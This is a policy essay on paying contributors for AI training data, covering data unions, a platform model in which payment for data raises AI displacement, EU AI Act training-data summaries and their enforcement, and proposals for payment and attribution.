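Lanier, Weyl and their colleagues make an economic and a moral case for paying people for their data. Unpaid people have little reason to produce the most useful data, so AI systems may be worse than they could be. If AI replaces many jobs, wages for data could also let people share in the gains and recognise that the systems depend on them. The group doesn't expect a market for this data to develop without pressure from competitors, unions or governments, because a few large companies account for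 most of the demand and benefit from getting the data free.

Part of their prediction has come true. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI labs, had annual revenue of about $450 million according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, and it pays those experts by the hour. This supports the claim that payment brings in better data. However, the labs are paying for new work they can specify, and an old forum post doesn't become more useful when its author is paid.

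The most serious problem for ordinary users is that the payments are small. Vana has attracted more than a million contributors, but told reporters that a typical person receives only a few dollars. Bargaining together could raise that figure, as it did at *Le Monde*, but people who share their browsing habits are far more numerous and easier to replace than a newspaper's journalists. Critics also worry that paying for personal data would encourage poorer people to sell their privacy. If the aim is to spread the gains from AI, taxes and public spending would also reach people whose data nobody wants to buy.

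Supporters of data unions can answer that taxes don't give people a say in how companies use their work. That is a good reason to want the unions even if the payments are small, but it is more about control than wages.

### When payment increases displacement

Payment can also change how companies compete with the people they pay. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI content trained on it, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. Displacement here means customers buy AI content instead of a creator's work.

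In their model, customers have different tastes, spread evenly along a line with one creator at each end. A customer values a creator's work less the further it is from their taste, but AI can match any taste exactly. One creator produces higher-quality work than the other. A creator whose income from the platform doesn't cover their costs leaves and takes their training data with them.

Without payment for data, creators earn money only when their own work sells. A platform that needs data from two creators therefore keeps the price of their work low enough for the weaker one to sell a little and stay. Once the platform has to share AI revenue, the weaker creator's share is enough to keep her. The platform no longer needs her to make sales, so it raises the price of creators' work and steers customers towards AI content, which earns more.

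The table shows one of their cases. The two creators have qualities of 0.7 and 0.4, and each receives 30% of the revenue from their own work. Where the platform pays for data, they also split 30% of AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI content | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Stronger creator's share of sales | 35% | 7.5% |
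| Weaker creator's share of sales | 5% | 0% |
| AI's share of sales | 60% | 92.5% |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Platform's income | 0.429 | 0.389 |

The AI is no better or cheaper in the second column. Both creators earn more, the weaker one about fifteen times as much, although nobody buys her work. The platform earns less, so in this case it would pay for data only if the law required it. Customers are worse off because the cheaper human work is no longer available, but the combined benefit to all parties rises because more people get content that matches their taste.

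Someone who thinks payment should give creators an income could welcome this outcome, but someone who thinks it should keep people making and selling art would not. The latter might also worry about the quality of new work when nobody is buying it. Luo and colleagues don't examine this because their model treats the quality of creators' work as fixed.

The result also depends on the equal split and on how much effort customers need to get what they want from the AI. If the effort is great enough, the weaker creator starts selling again. If her data does little for AI quality, paying by contribution instead of equally would credit her more accurately but may leave her with too little to stay at the same prices.

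Above all, the platform has to control the price of human work and be at risk of losing its training data. A developer that trained a chatbot on copied web pages meets neither condition, because it doesn't set the price of novels and writers can't take back what the chatbot has already learned from their work. Such a developer has no reason to protect writers' sales even when it pays them nothing, so the model gives little reason to think that writers would lose customers if the developer paid them for past use.

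## What training data governance needs from credit

Training data governance covers the laws, contracts and checks that determine which data developers may use, what they must reveal about it and what they owe for it. Most of these tasks don't require measuring how much a contributor's data improved a model.

| Task | Does it need a credit score? | Level | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing sources | No | Dataset or site | A record of what the developer collected |
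| Honouring consent and refusals | No | Work or site, or person for personal data | A way to recognise the material, including copies |
| Paying a flat fee | No | Work | Proof of inclusion and ownership |
| Paying by contribution | Yes | Sector to set the total, site or work to divide it | Valuation or attribution scores |
| Auditing | Only if payments depend on scores | Same as the claim being checked | Access to the developer's records |
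| Removing unlawful data | No | File | A match with known material |
| Tracing the cause of a harmful output | Yes, for attribution | Document or dataset | A rough ranking of influence |

When a contributor refuses AI training, the lineage of their text can matter even if its value doesn't. If Ann forbids training on her text, a developer has to leave it out whether it is worth 60 points or nothing. Her words are also in Ben's edit and Cat's repost, so besides deleting her file, the developer has to find those copies and decide whether her refusal covers Ben's version. This requires text matching and a record of who wrote what, but not a utility function.

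Similarly, a developer that finds an illegal image in its collection must remove it, however little the model learned from it. But if a model keeps recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, the developer may not know which documents caused this, and an attribution method can narrow the search. A rough ranking is good enough because someone can read the top documents before deleting anything. A payment scheme needs more accuracy, since nobody will check millions of scores by hand.

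A rule also has to specify what unit it applies to. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that AI researchers count tokens, economists discuss datasets and regulators deal with individual records. A law that gave "contributors" a share without defining the term would leave unclear whether it meant Dana, her posts or the forum that hosts them.

### What the EU makes developers publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The summary requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

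The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the level of detail:

- **Size:** one of three broad bands for each type of media.
- **Public datasets:** the name of any dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Scraped websites:** the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content the developer took. Small companies list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
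- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has licences from copyright owners and for which media, but not who the owners are.
- **Synthetic data:** the models that generated it, with a general description of the training data behind unreleased ones, if known and needed to protect people's rights.

Developers don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. The Commission says this protects trade secrets and fits the law's call for a "summary". The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a collection three thousand times smaller. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing these ranges over the precise figures on size and composition that the group had proposed. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data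 Record* notes that xAI's model is in the top band for text, images, audio and video, and that the bands often group very different models together.

The list of websites also has a large gap, because it covers only pages that the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it can name and link to it without listing any of the sites it contains. Ann's website could therefore supply a lot of text and never appear in the summary. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners on request whether they scraped a site that isn't on the list, but answering is voluntary.

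#### The summaries so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. The Swiss project Apertus did best. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 did worst, partly because it answered a question about the use of public data by stating that the company follows the law on personal information. (Microsoft may not have intended the document as its official summary.)

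More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so website owners couldn't look up their pages in the right archive. The lab's later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while one summary from the small French developer Pleias gets an A+ for both.

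Optional answers count towards these grades as if they were compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law. The missing lists of websites are harder to excuse. But even from a perfect summary, Ann would learn only that a developer had used her site or a dataset that might contain it. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such rules to nutrition labels and argue that the rules often miss their aims because policymakers give too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective.

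#### Refusals

EU copyright law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. Developers must explain in their copyright policies how they find and respect these opt-outs. Many owners opt out with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. The file covers only the site it is on, so Ann's file doesn't tell crawlers to avoid Cat's copy on another site. Owners who want to block a particular crawler also need its name, but the AI Accountability Lab found that Mistral and some other companies had left out their crawlers' names.

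The technology industry opposes some stronger measures. Wham (2026) argues in *Copyright & AI* that the Commission would make AI development harder and more expensive by requiring developers to follow ineffective opt-out methods, and supports international standards instead. This dispute is about how an owner can signal a refusal and what developers must do to detect it, so a better estimate of what the owner's text is worth wouldn't settle it.

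### Enforcement

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines, and has opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

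The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. The AI Accountability Lab says the office is also investigating the training summaries.

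These powers don't extend to deciding who contributed what. The Commission's notice rules out work-by-work checks, so the AI Office can fine a developer for a vague summary but won't check whether Ann's essay was in the training set. She would have to use mediation or go to court. The AI Office is also limited by staffing, as the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

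California's training data law, AB 2013, has a similar limit. It requires summaries of datasets but not a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI. In November 2026, the company asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, and the appeals court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

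### Proposals for payment

Neither the AI Act nor California's law makes developers pay contributors. Lawmakers elsewhere have considered payment, mostly without trying to measure each person's contribution.

In December 2025, a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central organisation, which would pass the money on through bodies that represent different kinds of work. The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would instead let owners refuse, or claim payment from companies that used their work. The amount would depend partly on the company's size and on how much its output competed with the originals.

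The turnover fee proposed by the European Parliament's rapporteur could also work without individual scores. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on copyright and AI but created no right to payment. In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records to find out whether it had used their work. It would not require the developer to pay them.

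The US government has argued that developers shouldn't have to pay to train on publishers' work. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department told a New York court in September 2026 that such training is fair use. The department said licensing costs would threaten national security and limit training to the largest companies. *The New York Times*, one of the publishers, replied that AI companies simply need to pay fairly. The filing doesn't bind the court. But if judges accept the department's view of fair use, developers will owe authors nothing under American copyright law for lawful training, even if someone could accurately measure each author's contribution.

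The AI Act's copyright duties apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. An American developer might therefore have to respect a European opt-out for training that would be free and lawful in the United States.

### The records that credit requires

Payment by contribution would need far more information than any of these laws makes public.

| What credit needs | What the EU summary reveals | Who could hold the rest in confidence |
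|---|---|---|
| The full training set | Main public datasets and the most-scraped sites | The developer, with an auditor able to inspect it |
| Lineage | Which models generated synthetic data, but not who copied or edited whose text | A registry run by archives or collecting societies |
| Contributors' identities | Nothing | A payment agency |
| The utility function | Nothing | Anyone, if published, with the test questions kept by an auditor |
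| The model or its training run | Nothing beyond general facts | The developer, with tests run under supervision |

Lineage is the hardest record to supply because often nobody has it. A developer can provide a list of files, but that list won't show that Cat copied from Ann. The other records mostly exist, or would exist if a developer chose to keep them.

Developers need to keep some of the records used to assign credit before a dispute arises. For example, a developer that keeps only the finished weights can't apply In-Run Data Shapley later. Records of older models may already be gone, so the Commission's notice lets developers leave gaps in summaries of models released before August 2025 if they explain why they can't reasonably recover the information. A sensible minimum would be for developers to keep the list of files, the order of training and some saved versions, and to deposit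 a digital fingerprint of them with an auditor. The fingerprint would reveal any later changes without revealing the contents.

The utility function should be only partly public. Contributors can't judge whether a rule is fair unless they know what it rewards. But if they also know the exact test questions, they can write texts that answer those questions and little else. A developer could publish the subjects, the scoring method and the treatment of small coalitions, and have an auditor keep the questions secret.

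Competition is a further reason for confidentiality, since a publisher that inspects a developer's training set might learn about a rival's licences. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under a draft EU procedure, companies under investigation would get access to the case file only through outside advisers. Authors' advisers could examine training records on similar terms and report only what concerned their clients. The AI Office could in principle demand much of this material already, but it would do so to check compliance and has no duty to calculate anyone's share.

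### Arguments for contributor-level credit

Credit is attractive mainly because it ties payment to use, whereas a flat fee gives authors little reason to care what the model learns from their work.

The argument for paying contributors according to use works better for large groups than for individuals, because one writer's effect on a large model is too small to measure reliably. Payment to a whole news sector or a large archive could still be based on use, though less precisely.

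Credit could also encourage better data. Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing*, propose an auction for institutions such as hospitals and publishers. The buyer ranks each seller by

asking price / (quality score × estimated contribution)

and buys from those with the lowest results. Suppose the buyer wants one dataset. Dana asks $20 for data with a quality score of 0.8 and an estimated contribution of 5, which gives a result of 5. Eli asks $6 for data with a quality of 0.5 and a contribution of 2, which gives 6. Dana wins although her price is higher. She receives $24, the most she could have asked without losing to Eli, so she has no reason to exaggerate her costs.

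The auction shows how a contribution score can improve a purchase, but it requires sellers to trust the quality score and the contribution estimate. If the buyer lowered Dana's estimated contribution from 5 to 4, Eli would win. Like other payments meant to improve data, the auction also works only for data that someone can still decide to produce or withhold.

Perhaps the best argument for credit is that it would make developers keep proper records. The EU summaries are weak, perhaps because little depends on their details. If authors' income depended on an accurate list of sources, thousands of them would have a reason to check it. Opponents can reply that legislators could require the same records directly and fine companies that don't keep them. That would be simpler, and it wouldn't give developers a financial reason to leave out an expensive source. But it would rely on a regulator with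 the staff and the will to check.

### Arguments against it

The practical objection to making developers' legal duties depend on a credit score is that developers can argue about the score for years, because nearly every choice behind it is open to dispute. Meanwhile, they could put off even duties that don't need a score, such as naming their crawlers.

Supporters can answer that a legislature does not have to link them. The EU began enforcing disclosure without agreeing on any method of valuation. Payment could similarly begin with a flat rate, then move to scores for groups where an independent test had shown the scores to be reliable. This answer seems right for disclosure and refusals but only partly reassuring for payment, because people who do well under the flat rate will resist the move to scores.

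Credit may also help contributors less than it appears to. Wührl and colleagues point out that reliable valuations would make contributions easier to compare but wouldn't remove differences in power. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues consider it inconceivable for now that bloggers and small newspapers could each negotiate licences with every large developer. Exact valuations wouldn't solve that problem, but they could help an association that negotiated for all of them.

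#### Personal data

Paying individual contributors requires identifying them. To pay Dana for her forum posts, the payer must link her username to her legal name, bank account and tax records. To stop her from claiming under two names, the payer must also link all her accounts, even if she used one to discuss bicycles and another to ask about an illness. Most forum users would receive only a tiny payment in return for this loss of privacy.

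Even the score could reveal private information about Dana, because a published payment for posts on a disease support forum would show that she had written there. Lineage records may also preserve the link between Dana and a post she later deleted. Sadeddine and colleagues note that European data protection law lets people correct or withdraw their personal data, but that people lose this control once a language model has been trained on it. A permanent register of authors would be another place from which they would have to remove their data.

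A scheme could reduce the loss of privacy by identifying only people who chose to claim payment. It could also divide the records, so that a payment agency knew Dana's name and the amount she was owed while an auditor knew which posts had earned it. Paying the forum or a common fund instead would avoid most of the privacy problem. But voluntary claims leave money unpaid, divided records make fraud harder to detect, and a common fund no longer pays people for what they wrote. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the balance between governance and privacy among the field's open problems.

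### Letting the people involved choose the rule

Wührl and colleagues' human-centric framework, from February 2026, starts from the view that no single method of attribution can suit everyone. A novelist may want money, while a scientist may be happy to have a model use a paper for free as long as it cites the paper. The framework leaves the rule to negotiation and has three steps:

1. Identify the use, such as checking facts or helping people write fiction, and the groups it affects. These can include creators, publishers, online platforms, AI companies and readers.
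2. Negotiate what attribution should achieve, for example income, recognition or a way to check sources.
3. Decide what to attribute, how to establish the link and in what order to show the sources.

The groups can choose among three criteria for the link: the output resembles the work, the work influenced the model, or the developer used the work at any stage. The last takes the least work if the developer cooperates, and it needs no score. It would suit contributors who want public acknowledgement, such as some Wikipedia editors. The first two can give very different results for the same output, so choosing between them is partly a decision about who benefits.

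When many sources match, Wührl and colleagues would favour the oldest, to remove the incentive to make copies. In the running example, Ann would get credit for her words however often Cat reposted them, and Ben would keep credit for his additions because they first appeared in his version. The rule is much simpler than a precedence constraint, but it needs reliable dates and gives no credit for later independent work.

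Wührl and colleagues cite an agreement between the AI company ProRata and a Danish press organisation as early evidence that negotiation can work. The organisation represents 99% of the country's news industry. ProRata built a service that uses news articles to answer questions, and publishers control which articles it can use. The company promises half of its revenue to content partners on its website, but the terms of the Danish deal are secret.

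This is good evidence that a united group can bargain successfully. It is weaker evidence about training, because ProRata's service looks up articles when it answers a question and so has a record of which ones it retrieved. A model trained on an article months earlier has no such record. The deal also may not reflect the interests of individual journalists, as Wührl and colleagues acknowledge.

They also imagine a writing assistant that combines two payments. Every author in the training set would get part of a licence fee, plus a small extra payment when the assistant suggested something close to a rare element of their work. The extra payment would rise if the user kept the suggestion. Because it depends on resemblance, the scheme wouldn't need to measure each author's effect on the model. But the assistant would have to log which suggestions people saw and used, so the scheme would collect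 personal data about users as well as authors.

The framework's weakness is that it doesn't determine what happens when the groups fail to agree. Wührl and colleagues accept that results may reflect bargaining power more than people's interests, and they expect weaker groups to build coalitions and negotiate again, as workers did over labour rights. Danish publishers could negotiate as a coalition because one organisation represented nearly all of them. Nobody represents the people who wrote forum posts, and many of them don't know that a developer has used their work.
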